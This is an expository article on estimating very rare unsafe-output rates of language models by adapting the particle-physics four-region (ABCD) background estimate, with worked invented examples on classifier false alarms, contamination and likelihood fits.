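# Estimating rare unsafe model outputs from correlated proxy scores

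## Unsafe-output rates and the limits of counting

The unsafe-output rate of a language model is the share of its outputs, over a stated distribution of prompts, that meet a stated definition of harm. Very small rates matter because deployed models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a billion queries, a failure that occurs once in a million replies happens about a thousand times.

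When failures are common, an evaluator can read a random sample of outputs and count them. When failures are rare, the sample would have to be too large to read, so the evaluator relies on quicker, indirect measures, such as the score of a harm classifier (a second model trained to recognise harmful text). These measures make mistakes, which can easily outnumber the failures. Particle physicists face the same problem when they look for a few unusual collisions among many ordinary ones that resemble them. One of their methods, the four-region or ABCD estimate, combines two imperfect measures to predict the number of false alarms. No published study appears to have applied it to language-model outputs, so the case for using it there rests on derivation and invented examples.

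### What the rate measures

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a formal definition with an input distribution D, a model M and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output. The quantity they want is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D. Their models were deterministic and always chose the likeliest next token. A deployed chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on Monday and harmful instructions on Tuesday. The definition then needs a second source of chance:

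r = Pr(C(y) = 1), where x is a random prompt from D and y is a random reply of the model to x.

Jones and colleagues call the share of replies to a fixed prompt x that show the unsafe behaviour the elicitation probability, p(x). The overall rate r is the average of p(x) over all traffic, so very different models can have the same r. For example, every prompt might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe reply in one model, while in another, one prompt in a million might produce an unsafe reply every time and the rest never do. If users send n independently drawn prompts, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ for both models, or 63% for a million prompts at a rate of one in a million. The risks differ when somebody can choose or repeat a prompt, because a user who finds the bad prompt in the second model gets an unsafe reply on every attempt.

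An unsafe-output rate also needs an explicit unit of counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were bad. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive responses. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, finds the same ambiguity in medicine, where dividing the same harms by model outputs, clinical decisions or patient encounters can give different rates.

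*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of unsafe output in real traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, it gives 110.2 cases of disallowed sexual content per 100,000 assistant turns and 3.7 cases in the self-harm category. The rate of extremist content from the earlier GPT-5 was 0.1 per 100,000, or one in a million, so a single false positive in a sample of a million turns would double the estimate. These rates depend on labels from a GPT-5 grader and apply only to the traffic studied, which excluded business accounts, programmatic access and conversations with attached files.

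### Counting and the rule of three

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent outputs from a model whose unsafe-output rate is r, and finds k unsafe outputs. The count k follows a binomial distribution, and the natural estimate of r is k/n. When r is small, the standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of r, is about 1/√(nr), where nr is the expected number of unsafe outputs. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred unsafe outputs. If r is one in a million, the evaluator would have to read about a hundred million outputs to find that many.

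An evaluator who counts rare unsafe outputs will usually find none. If the true rate is one in a million, a sample of a million outputs has a 37% chance of containing no unsafe output, and a sample of ten thousand has a 99% chance. Wu and Hilton note that once the probability falls well below 1/n, where n is the sample size, the sample mean is almost always zero, so an evaluator can't use it to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

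A sample with no unsafe outputs still gives an upper bound on the unsafe-output rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no unsafe outputs in n draws is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives r ≈ 2.996/n, which is usually rounded to 3/n and called the rule of three. Drug researchers have used this rule for decades, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had the side effect being studied. To rule out a rate above one in a million at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs three million outputs with no unsafe replies, and a judge who would have recognised an unsafe reply.

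That last condition is hard to meet, and Williams and colleagues planned for a weaker judge. They wanted to be able to say that no new kind of misbehaviour had appeared in a sample of about 700,000 turns. They assumed that their audit would detect any type that occurred at least ten times, allowed for up to ten such types, and limited the overall chance of a miss to 5%. With these assumptions, the smallest rate they could exclude was 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 expected events in the sample. The rule of three would have given 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the same work, gives the method's practical lower limit as one in 200,000 messages.

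Public safety benchmarks are far smaller. In July 2026 Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with what the arithmetic demands. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Zero harms in 520 gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest suite in the audit has 2,100 items, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%. Kaur also calculated how often an unsafe model would pass with a clean sheet:

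| True harm rate | Clean on 520 prompts | Clean on 2,100 | Clean on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites in the audit are large enough to test for harms as frequent as one in a hundred, for which 299 prompts keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. Kaur finds the suites several orders of magnitude too small for rare harms, though the size of the shortfall depends on the standard chosen. For harms that occur once in 100,000 outputs, the same 5% criterion requires 299,572 prompts, about 140 times as many as the largest suite contains.

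The harm rates in the audit are assumptions rather than measurements, and the suites do not all test the same thing (one measures whether models refuse harmless requests). The arithmetic also treats prompts as independent, but benchmark prompts tend to come in families of near-paraphrases. With ten prompts per family and a within-family correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. A clean result on benchmark prompts also does not bound the unsafe-output rate in real traffic unless something links the two distributions, and a larger benchmark does not fix this.

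### Why one classifier is not enough

People cannot read three million outputs, but a classifier can score each one, and an engineer can set a threshold above which an output is flagged. At that threshold, the classifier's detection rate is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Medical writers call the detection rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity".

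Suppose 10 of a million outputs are unsafe, and a classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the unsafe outputs and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so a randomly chosen flagged output has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being unsafe.

If a classifier has detection rate d and false-alarm rate a, and unsafe outputs occur at rate r, the share of its flags that are correct is dr / (dr + a(1 − r)), a formula that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies to monitors of language models. When r is much smaller than a, most flags are false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the interventions are justified. If one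 in a thousand is, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep that share at 47.4%. By the same calculation, if ten outputs in a million are unsafe, the classifier can flag only one harmless output in 100,000. Benchmark scores don't reveal this problem because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes, benchmark designers set the share of harmful cases far above anything in deployment.

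To estimate a rate, however, one does not need to know which flags are true. One needs only their number, and if the false-alarm rate is known, subtraction should supply it. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. The share of outputs that the classifier flags, f, has two parts:

f = d·r + a·(1 − r)

Solving for r gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

r = (f − a) / (d − a)

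The corrected estimate of the unsafe-output rate is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, the flag rate is 1.00089%. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate leaves 0.00089%, and dividing by 0.89 gives 0.001%, the correct ten in a million.

The estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate because it subtracts one number from another that is almost equal to it. Suppose the true rate of unsafe outputs is 10 per million and the false-alarm rate is 1%. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate, in either direction, shifts the estimate by about eleven times the true rate. An evaluator who believes the false-alarm rate is 0.99% will estimate 122 unsafe outputs per million. One who believes it is 1.01% will estimate −102 per million, which an analyst would have to report as zero.

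Nobody knows a classifier's false-alarm rate, a, that precisely. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about a million labelled harmless outputs, and reducing the resulting error in r to the size of r itself takes about 125 million. The flag count also has sampling noise of about 100 flags either way in a million outputs, compared with the 9 flags that unsafe outputs add. Running the classifier on more outputs makes this noise proportionally smaller without more labelling, but it doesn't reduce the error in a.

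The classifier's false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless material it receives. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of alarms from industrial vibration sensors, used human reviewers in place of a classifier and put their false-positive rate at 5 to 10% in batches of clear cases and 15 to 30% in a batch with many hard ones. The field is different and the error rates are much higher, but chatbot traffic also changes, and a shift of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate is enough to ruin the estimate.

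The corrected estimate also becomes unstable when d and a are close together, because the denominator is then near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). When the classifier flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a customer-facing agent in which the automatic judge flagged nothing, and concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

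The method does work on rare events when the false-alarm rate is close to zero. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched 5,018,079 Texas police reports of road crashes for mentions of a pregnant person. A keyword screen picked out 6,840 reports, and a language classifier confirmed 5,333 of them. They then ran the classifier on 499,306 of the remaining reports to check for missed cases. The classifier's specificity against human labels was 1.000 to three decimals, and the corrected total was 5,467, or about one report in 920. A false-alarm rate of 1% over the whole collection would have added about 50,000 false cases. Harmful chatbot replies are harder to count because they lack the few predictable words that police officers use to record pregnancy, and they may be a hundred times rarer.

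### A second proxy

Rafe and Das had two measures that were easy to run, the keyword screen and the classifier. Such measures are proxies, meaning they are associated with the thing of interest but do not define it. For unsafe outputs, one proxy can be the classifier's score on the reply and another can be a feature of the prompt, such as whether it mentions a poison. Setting a threshold on each proxy divides the outputs into four regions. The counts below are invented and describe one million harmless outputs.

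| | Prompt feature high | Prompt feature low |
|---|---|---|
| **Output score high** | A: 200 | B: 9,800 |
| **Output score low** | C: 19,800 | D: 970,200 |

Region A is the target region, where unsafe outputs should concentrate, and B, C and D are the comparison regions. Physicists call these the signal region and control regions, and some of their papers letter the table differently. In this example, 1% of harmless outputs have a high score and 2% have the prompt feature. Only 200 harmless outputs are in A, compared with the 10,000 false alarms that the score alone would produce.

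The figure of 200 is 2% of 1% of a million. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the two proxies are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose that in a crowd of 1,000 people, 300 wear glasses and 500 have a birthday before July. Birthdays have no bearing on eyesight, so about half of the 300 people with glasses, or 150, should have a birthday before July.

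Conditional independence is independence within one class of cases. Two colleagues commute from different towns. Each is late on 10% of ordinary days and 80% of snowy days, and neither affects the other. Out of 100 days, 10 are snowy, so each colleague is late on 17 days. Multiplying their overall rates of lateness would give about 3 days when both are late, but both are late on about 7, because snow delays them both. Among the snowy days alone, knowing that one colleague is late doesn't help predict whether the other is, and the same is true among the ordinary days.

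Both proxies tend to be high when an output is unsafe, so across all traffic they are high together slightly more often than the product of their separate rates predicts, even if they are independent within each class. With ten unsafe outputs in a million, this excess is tiny, but the estimate depends entirely on it. The evaluator therefore needs the proxies to be independent among the harmless outputs. If they are, the counts in B, C and D predict how many harmless outputs belong in A, and the evaluator doesn't need a false-alarm rate from another dataset.

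The condition may not hold. Epidemiologists rely on a similar one when they estimate the size of a population from overlapping, incomplete lists. Rafe and Das, drawing on a 1995 review by Hook and Regal, name independence between sources as one of the two assumptions that fail most often. It could easily fail here too. Suppose a pharmacology student asks about the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and the model gives a correct and harmless answer. The prompt mentions a poison and the answer gets a high score, both because of the topic.

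## The four-region estimate

An evaluator estimates the number of unsafe outputs in region A by counting all outputs there and subtracting the number of harmless ones predicted from the counts in B, C and D.

### Deriving the formula

Among N harmless outputs, a share p have a high output score and a share q have the prompt feature. If the two proxies are independent among harmless outputs, a share p × q have both. The same reasoning gives the expected count in every region. Setting N = 1,000,000, p = 1% and q = 2% reproduces the invented counts from the previous section.

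| Region | Output score | Prompt feature | Expected harmless outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | high | N·p·q | 200 |
| B | high | low | N·p·(1 − q) | 9,800 |
| C | low | high | N·(1 − p)·q | 19,800 |
| D | low | low | N·(1 − p)·(1 − q) | 970,200 |

Multiplying B by C gives N²·p·q·(1 − p)·(1 − q). Dividing by D cancels one N and both of the bracketed terms, which leaves N·p·q, the expected count in A:

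A = B × C / D

With the example counts, 9,800 × 19,800 / 970,200 = 200.

The evaluator doesn't need to know N, p or q. This is the method's main advantage, because the Rogan-Gladen correction requires a very precise value of p, the false-alarm rate.

The formula also implies independence. Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2020) point out in *ABCDisCo* that it is equivalent to N × A = (A + B) × (A + C), where A + B is the number of harmless outputs with a high score and A + C is the number with the prompt feature. Dividing both sides by N² gives the definition of independence, in which the share with both properties equals the product of the two separate shares. The formula therefore holds for the expected harmless counts if and only if the proxies are independent at the chosen thresholds. Independence at a single pair of thresholds is enough, though Kasieczka and colleagues add that independence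 across a range of thresholds makes the estimate more robust. A linear correlation of zero is not enough, since two uncorrelated measures can still depend on each other.

### The transfer factor

We can also write the formula as B × (C/D), where C/D is the ratio of low-scoring outputs with the prompt feature to those without it. In the example this is 19,800 / 970,200, or one output with the feature for every 49 without. If the proxies are independent, the same ratio holds among high-scoring harmless outputs, so with 9,800 outputs in B we would expect 9,800 / 49 = 200 harmless outputs in A.

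Physicists call C/D a transfer factor. *Study of ZZ and ZH production in the bbττ final state* (2026), from the CMS Collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider, multiplies the count in B by C/D to predict one of its backgrounds, which are ordinary collisions that resemble the ones physicists are looking for. The two proxies can also swap roles. B/D is about one in 99, and multiplying it by the 19,800 outputs in C gives 200 again.

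In this version, independence means that the prompt feature is as common among high-scoring harmless replies as among low-scoring ones, which an evaluator can reason about directly. This probably doesn't hold for questions about painkiller doses, because they raise both proxies.

A transfer factor can also come from neighbouring data. In *Search for nonresonant production of strongly coupled dark matter in proton-proton collisions* (2026), CMS sorted collisions by their number of unusual jets (narrow sprays of particles). The category with the most such jets had too few collisions for a reliable ratio, so the physicists used B/D from the next category down. They first checked in simulation that the ratio varied by only 1.6% between the other categories and across three years of data, and they added an uncertainty for this substitution. An evaluator with little Welsh traffic might use a ratio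 from English traffic, but would need a similar check that the ratio stays the same across languages.

### The excess and its error

Suppose B, C and D contain the same counts as before, and the evaluator finds 260 outputs in A. The predicted number of harmless outputs in A is 200, so the excess is 60.

How far could chance alone have moved this figure? If outputs arrive independently, each count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count of n therefore has a standard deviation of about √n, and its relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the mean) is about 1/n. When independent quantities are multiplied or divided, their relative variances add, as long as they are small. The relative variance of the prediction is therefore:

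1/B + 1/C + 1/D

In the example, this is 1/9,800 + 1/19,800 + 1/970,200, or 0.000154. Its square root is 1.24%, and 1.24% of 200 is about 2.5, so the prediction is 200 ± 2.5. The count in A has a standard deviation of √260, or about 16.1. Combining the two errors gives √(260 + 6.1) = 16.3, so the excess is 60 ± 16.

The count in A contributes 98% of the variance in this estimate because A is much smaller than B and C. Multiplying the relative variance of the prediction by A² gives its variance as A × (A/B + A/C + A/D), where A is the predicted count. In the example the sum in brackets is about 0.03, so the prediction adds only 3% to the variance that 200 harmless outputs would produce in A anyway. Labelling more harmless outputs or refining the thresholds in B and C would hardly help, but more traffic would. Ten times as many outputs with the same proportions would give an excess of 600 ±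 52, which cuts the relative error from 27% to 9%.

A slightly different calculation tests whether A contains any unsafe outputs. If there were none, the excess would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(200 + 6.1), or about 14. An excess of 60 is 4.2 standard deviations above zero. Sampling noise of about 100 flags would have hidden this excess if only the output score had been used.

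The error formula accounts only for random variation in independent counts. In real traffic, one user who rephrases the same harmless question 40 times can add 40 outputs to A, which makes the true spread wider than the formula gives. An evaluator can limit this by counting users or conversations instead of single replies. The formula also leaves out any error from dependence between the proxies, and more traffic does not reduce that error.

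The thresholds also affect the result, because a lower score threshold brings both more unsafe outputs and more harmless ones into A. In *Search for resonant production of lepton-enriched semivisible jets in proton-proton collisions* (2026), CMS used two scores from a neural network as the proxies. The physicists looked for thresholds that gave a high ratio of expected signal to the square root of the total count in A, with a penalty where the four-region prediction did not match the simulated background. In one category they set both thresholds at 0.65, which kept about 75% of the simulated signal in A and removed about 90% of the background. In the running example, the ratio is 60/√260, or 3.7. A looser threshold that added 5 unsafe outputs and 200 harmless ones would lower it to 65/√465, or 3.0.

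Any threshold also discards information, since an output just above it counts the same as one far above it. *Improvement and generalization of ABCD method with Bayesian inference* (2024) proposes mixture models, which describe the data as a blend of signal and background. These models use the full range of each measure and can handle more than two measures, but the analyst has to make other assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

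### Use in particle physics

Physicists use the four-region estimate when they can't calculate a background well enough from theory, usually for collisions that produce many jets. Choi and Oh (2019), in *Improved Extrapolation Methods of Data-driven Background Estimations in High Energy Physics*, explain that for many processes the theoretical uncertainty exceeds the statistical uncertainty of the data, and that the calculations get worse as the number of jets rises. Evaluators of language models have a similar problem because no theory predicts how often a classifier will give a harmless reply a high score.

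The simple version of the method was already familiar by 2012, when the ATLAS Collaboration referred to its "traditional implementation" in *A search for prompt lepton-jets in pp collisions* (2012). A CMS review, *Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* (2024), describes the method as one of the most widely used ways to estimate backgrounds from data. ATLAS published a technical note on it, *Using the ABCD method for data-driven background estimation*, in 2026. Some physicists call the ABCD method the matrix method. Choi and Oh, like the CMS review, use D for the target region, so their formula is D = B × C / A.

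The two measures can be pass-or-fail conditions instead of continuous scores. In *Search for long-lived heavy neutral leptons in signatures with one prompt muon* (2026), CMS looked for hypothetical heavy relatives of the neutrino and used two such conditions. One was a veto based on the inner tracking detector. The other combined three requirements, and a collision had to meet all of them to pass. An evaluator could likewise combine several tests of a prompt into one yes-or-no feature.

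An ATLAS paper, *Search for the low-mass isotropic signature of QCD instantons in pp collisions* (2026), shows the whole procedure. Instantons are quantum jumps between different vacuum states of the strong nuclear force, predicted by theory but not confirmed by experiment. A collision that produces one should send out particles fairly evenly in all directions. Ordinary collisions are far more numerous, and simulations of them depend on adjustable settings, so the physicists wanted to estimate this background from the data.

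They described each collision by five quantities, including the number of particle tracks and how evenly the tracks spread around the beam. A neural network turned these into two scores, X and Y. They trained the network to separate simulated instantons from simulated ordinary collisions with each score, and penalised dependence between the scores among the ordinary collisions. Thresholds on X and Y defined the four regions.

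ATLAS wanted to know how the background was distributed within A as well as how large it was. The physicists divided A into a grid of small bins and applied the formula to each:

A_ij = B_i × C_j / D

Here B_i and C_j are the strips of B and C that line up with the bin. The scores still depended on each other slightly, so the physicists ran the same calculation on simulated ordinary collisions, where they knew the right answer. They used the discrepancies to correct each bin. They then adjusted the background model in bins where they expected almost no instantons, and looked for an excess in bins where they expected instantons to add more than 4% to the background.

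Those bins contained 32,789 collisions. The fit attributed 28,800 ± 1,100 to ordinary background and 3,900 ± 1,100 to instantons, an excess of 3.5 standard deviations. Chance variation in a count of 32,789 is about 181, a sixth of the stated uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty came from the four-region estimate, which was wrong by up to 20% in these bins when the physicists tested it on one of their simulations. An uncorrected 20% error in the whole background would be larger than the signal.

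Two checks supported the result. The same analysis found no signal in two ranges of higher momentum, where instantons should be at least 30 times scarcer relative to the background. When ATLAS based the bin corrections on one simulation instead of the average of three, the excess was smaller but still 3.0 standard deviations. Even so, the paper does not claim a discovery, and it names the modelling of the background as the main limit on interpreting the excess. In the running example, with 260 outputs in A, the largest stated error is instead due to chance, but only because the example assumes perfect independence.

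### Unsafe outputs in the comparison regions

The four-region estimate assumes that the proxies are independent among harmless outputs. It also assumes that B, C and D contain few unsafe outputs, because the formula treats everything in them as harmless. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. For example, a user can ask how to make a neighbour ill without naming a poison. If the model gives a harmful answer, the reply scores high but the prompt lacks the feature, so the output falls in B.

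The size of the resulting error follows from the formula. Let h be the number of harmless outputs in a region, u the number of unsafe ones, and δ = u/h the contamination of that region. The count in B is then h_B(1 + δ_B), and similarly for C and D. The prediction becomes:

B × C / D = (h_B × h_C / h_D) × (1 + δ_B)(1 + δ_C) / (1 + δ_D)

The first bracket equals h_A, because the harmless outputs satisfy the formula. When the contaminations are small, their products are negligible and the prediction is approximately:

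h_A × (1 + δ_B + δ_C − δ_D)

Unsafe outputs in B or C raise the prediction and make the excess look smaller than it is, while those in D lower the prediction and make the excess look larger.

Suppose that 1,000 unsafe outputs join the 9,800 harmless ones in B, while A still contains 200 harmless and 60 unsafe outputs. The prediction rises to 10,800 × 19,800 / 970,200 = 220, and the apparent excess falls from 60 to 40. It is now 2.6 standard deviations from zero instead of 4.2. The same number of unsafe outputs does less damage in the larger regions:

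| Location of 1,000 extra unsafe outputs | Predicted harmless outputs in A | Apparent excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200.0 | 60.0 |
| B | 220.4 | 39.6 |
| C | 210.1 | 49.9 |
| D | 199.8 | 60.2 |

A contamination of about 10% in B has removed a third of the excess. Kasieczka and colleagues explain why such a modest percentage can matter so much. Physicists had usually been satisfied if the signal was a small fraction of the background in each comparison region. But the excess itself may be a small fraction of the background in A, and the contamination has to be small compared with that. They therefore define a normalised contamination, written here as R:

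R = (δ_B + δ_C − δ_D) / δ_A

To first order, the apparent excess is the true excess multiplied by 1 − R. In the example, δ_B is 1,000/9,800 = 0.102 and δ_A is 60/200 = 0.3, so R is 0.34 and the apparent excess is 60 × 0.66 ≈ 40. If B contained 2,940 unsafe outputs, the contamination would be 0.3 in both regions and the apparent excess would be zero.

Contamination can severely weaken a statistical test. Kasieczka and colleagues consider a target region with 1,000 background events and a signal one-tenth as large. Without contamination, the p-value (the chance that background alone would produce such a large excess) is 0.0015. Contamination of 4% in B raises it to 0.03, and 6% raises it to 0.1. Adding a 5% uncertainty to allow for possible contamination raises the p-value further, to 0.16 in the 4% case, which is too high to distinguish the real signal from chance.

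By this standard, contamination in the comparison regions is hard to judge without knowing the size of the signal in A. CMS found that its hypothetical heavy neutrinos would make up less than 1% of the collisions in B and D and at most 6% of those in C. Contamination of 6% in C would hide about 6% of the excess in A if signal and background were equal there, and about 60% if the signal were a tenth of the background.

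A better pair of proxies reduces the problem. If we ignore C and D, we can rewrite R as (u_B/u_A) × (h_A/h_B). The second factor is 1/49 in the example, because only 2% of harmless outputs have the prompt feature. If A and B held equal numbers of unsafe outputs, R would be about 2%. It is 34% because B holds almost 17 times as many as A. A prompt feature that covered more kinds of harmful request would move unsafe outputs from B to A, lowering the first factor, but if it also appeared in more harmless prompts, the second factor would rise.

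If the proxies are any good, unsafe outputs rarely score low on both, so contamination tends to occur in B and C and make the estimated excess too small. This error can lead an evaluator to conclude that a model is safer than it is, just as it can lead a physicist to miss a new particle.

The excess also differs from the unsafe-output rate. In the contaminated example, only 60 of the 1,060 unsafe outputs are in A, so even a perfect estimate for A would leave out 94% of them. Contamination of 1% in B would shift the prediction by only 2, yet it would amount to 98 unsafe outputs, more than A contains.

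### Fitting all four counts

An evaluator who knows how unsafe outputs are distributed over the four regions can use a statistical fit to allow for contamination. ATLAS used this approach in its 2012 search for lepton-jets because the simple formula breaks down when the comparison regions contain much signal or too few events. Another ATLAS paper, *Search for light long-lived neutral particles produced in pp collisions* (2019), used a similar fit to allow for a small amount of signal in regions B, C and D.

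The fit starts with the number of harmless outputs in A, h, and the number of unsafe outputs in A, u. Two ratios, τ_B and τ_C, give the number of harmless outputs in B and C for each harmless output in A. Independence then fixes the harmless count in D at τ_B × τ_C × h. Three further ratios, ε_B, ε_C and ε_D, give the number of unsafe outputs in each comparison region for every unsafe output in A. The expected counts are:

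| Region | Harmless | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | h | u |
| B | τ_B·h | ε_B·u |
| C | τ_C·h | ε_C·u |
| D | τ_B·τ_C·h | ε_D·u |

For any choice of these numbers, each region has an expected count m, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of observing n outputs there as mⁿe⁻ᵐ/n!. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the likelihood, and the fit finds the values that maximize it. *Implementation of the likelihood-based ABCD method for background estimation and hypothesis testing* (Proffitt, 2021) describes a Python version that makes no assumptions about the analysis around it, so an evaluator of language models could in principle use it too.

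The four observed counts can determine at most four unknowns. Modeling the harmless outputs takes three (h, τ_B and τ_C) and u is the fourth, so the three ε ratios must come from another source. Because there are as many unknowns as counts, the fit can usually match all four counts perfectly, so a good match is no evidence that the proxies are independent.

The contaminated example shows how much depends on the ε ratios. The observed counts are 260 in A, 10,800 in B, 19,800 in C and 970,200 in D. Assume that C and D contain no unsafe outputs. Removing the unsafe outputs from A and B must leave harmless counts that obey the formula, so:

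(260 − u) × 970,200 = (10,800 − ε_B·u) × 19,800

Each value of ε_B gives a different solution:

| Assumed unsafe outputs in B for each one in A | Unsafe outputs in A | Unsafe outputs in A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 44 | 265 |
| 10 | 50 | 547 |
| 16.7 (the true value) | 60 | 1,060 |
| 30 | 102 | 3,165 |

All five rows fit the four counts exactly, so the counts give no reason to prefer one row over another. Across the rows, the estimate for A varies by a factor of about 2.6, while the total varies by a factor of about 80.

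Knowing the ratios is still not enough if unsafe outputs are spread across the regions in the same way as harmless ones. In the example, there are 49 harmless outputs in B for each one in A. If unsafe outputs had the same ratio, they would raise the prediction for A by as much as they raised the count in A. The excess would be zero whether there were ten unsafe outputs or ten thousand, so the evaluator could not estimate their number. To get a single answer, the evaluator needs ε ratios that come from outside the four counts and describe a pattern that harmless outputs could not produce. When several comparison regions contain unsafe outputs, the equation can also have a second solution, which the evaluator can usually reject because it implies a negative number of harmless outputs.

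Physicists get the ratios from simulation. In the 2012 search, ATLAS simulated each kind of hypothetical particle and calculated how its collisions would divide among the regions. CMS did something similar in its search for strongly coupled dark matter, scaling the expected signal in all regions by a single signal strength. The simulated signal usually made up less than 1% of the comparison regions, but it reached about 10% of B and C in the categories with the most unusual jets. The result of such a fit applies only to the kind of particle simulated.

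There is no equivalent theory of where a language model's harmful replies will fall, so an evaluator would need labelled examples. Red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful replies, are easy to collect, but testers may name poisons more often than ordinary users do. If so, their examples would put too many unsafe outputs in A and make ε_B too low. Examples from real traffic avoid that bias, as long as the evaluator didn't use the same two proxies to find them. But they are scarce, and a few are not enough. In the example, a random sample of 18 of the 1,060 unsafe outputs would include only one from A on average, and would have a 35% chance of including none.

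## Three quantities the four regions can estimate

The relation A × D = B × C holds for any class of outputs in which the two proxies are independent. An evaluator who knows three of the counts for such a class can therefore solve for the fourth. So far the class has been harmless outputs and the unknown count has been A, but the same calculation can estimate other quantities when applied to other classes.

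| Quantity | Proxies must be independent among | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs expected in A, and from them the unsafe excess in A | harmless outputs | unsafe outputs in B, C and D |
| Outputs with a combination of features too rare to have been seen | all outputs | whether those outputs are unsafe |
| Unsafe outputs that two detectors both missed | unsafe outputs | kinds of harm that neither detector can find |

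Two proxies can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The two commuters in the earlier example were late independently of each other on snowy days and on ordinary days, but not over all 100 days together.

### From harm in A to the total rate

In the running example, the evaluator finds an excess of 60 unsafe outputs in A among a million outputs. Turning this into an unsafe-output rate requires one more number, the share s of all unsafe outputs that fall in A:

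total unsafe outputs = excess in A / s

If A contains 60 unsafe outputs per million, the total is 150 per million when s is 40% and about 1,060 per million when s is 5.7%, as in the contaminated example.

This step completes the correction from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). We can treat "high on both proxies" as a single test with a flag rate of 260 per million, a false-alarm rate of 200 per million and a detection rate of s. We can estimate the false-alarm rate from regions B, C and D, but not s.

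Suppose the evaluator knows that 80% of unsafe outputs have a high output score and 50% have the prompt feature. If the proxies are independent among unsafe outputs, s is 80% × 50% = 40%. Without that assumption, s is at most 50%, because only half of the unsafe outputs have the feature. It is at least 30%, because only 20% of unsafe outputs have a low score, so at least 30% must have both the feature and a high score. The total is then between 120 and 200 per million, a range of less than a factor of two even without knowing how the proxies depend on each other among unsafe outputs. With weaker proxies that each detect only 50% of unsafe outputs, s could be anything from zero to 50%, and the total would have no upper limit.

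The evaluator can also estimate s from a random sample of m labelled unsafe outputs. The relative variance of that estimate is (1 − s)/(s·m), which adds to the relative variance of the excess. With s = 40% and m = 20, the two terms are almost equal, and the estimated total is 150 ± 58. Labelling 100 examples would reduce the error to 45, and knowing s exactly would reduce it only to 41.

Red-team examples can bias s, just as they can bias the ε ratios. If 80% of harmful replies to red-team prompts fall in A but only 40% of harmful replies in ordinary traffic do, the evaluator will estimate 75 per million instead of 150. The examples also have to cover every kind of harm. If dangerous medical advice rarely falls in A and nobody has labelled any, it will be missing from the excess and the evaluator won't know to correct for it.

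The same step turns a null result into an upper bound. Suppose A had contained 205 outputs instead of 260. The excess would be 5 ± 14.5, with a 95% upper limit of about 29. Dividing by 40% gives a bound of 72 unsafe outputs per million. An evaluator using the rule of three would have to read about 41,000 random outputs and find none unsafe to get the same bound. The four-region estimate requires reading only enough outputs to learn s, but unlike the rule of three, it needs independence among harmless outputs.

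### Combinations too rare to have been seen

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how often two features occur together, whether or not the output is unsafe. For example, the evaluator might be concerned about very detailed instructions for making a toxin, written for a user who has mentioned a grudge. Suppose that 20 outputs in a million score above an extreme threshold for detail, 5,000 have the prompt feature, and none has both. If the two are independent among all outputs, the expected number with both is:

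20 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1

This is one in ten million, or about 100 cases a day for a service that handles a billion queries daily. The calculation is the same as the four-region formula, which also gives 20 × 5,000 / 994,980, or about 0.1.

By the rule of three, counting alone could only have shown that the combination occurs less than about three times per million. The estimate is 30 times lower, at 0.10 ± 0.02 per million. Its sampling error looks modest because the counts behind it, 20 and 5,000, have relative errors of 22% and 1.4%.

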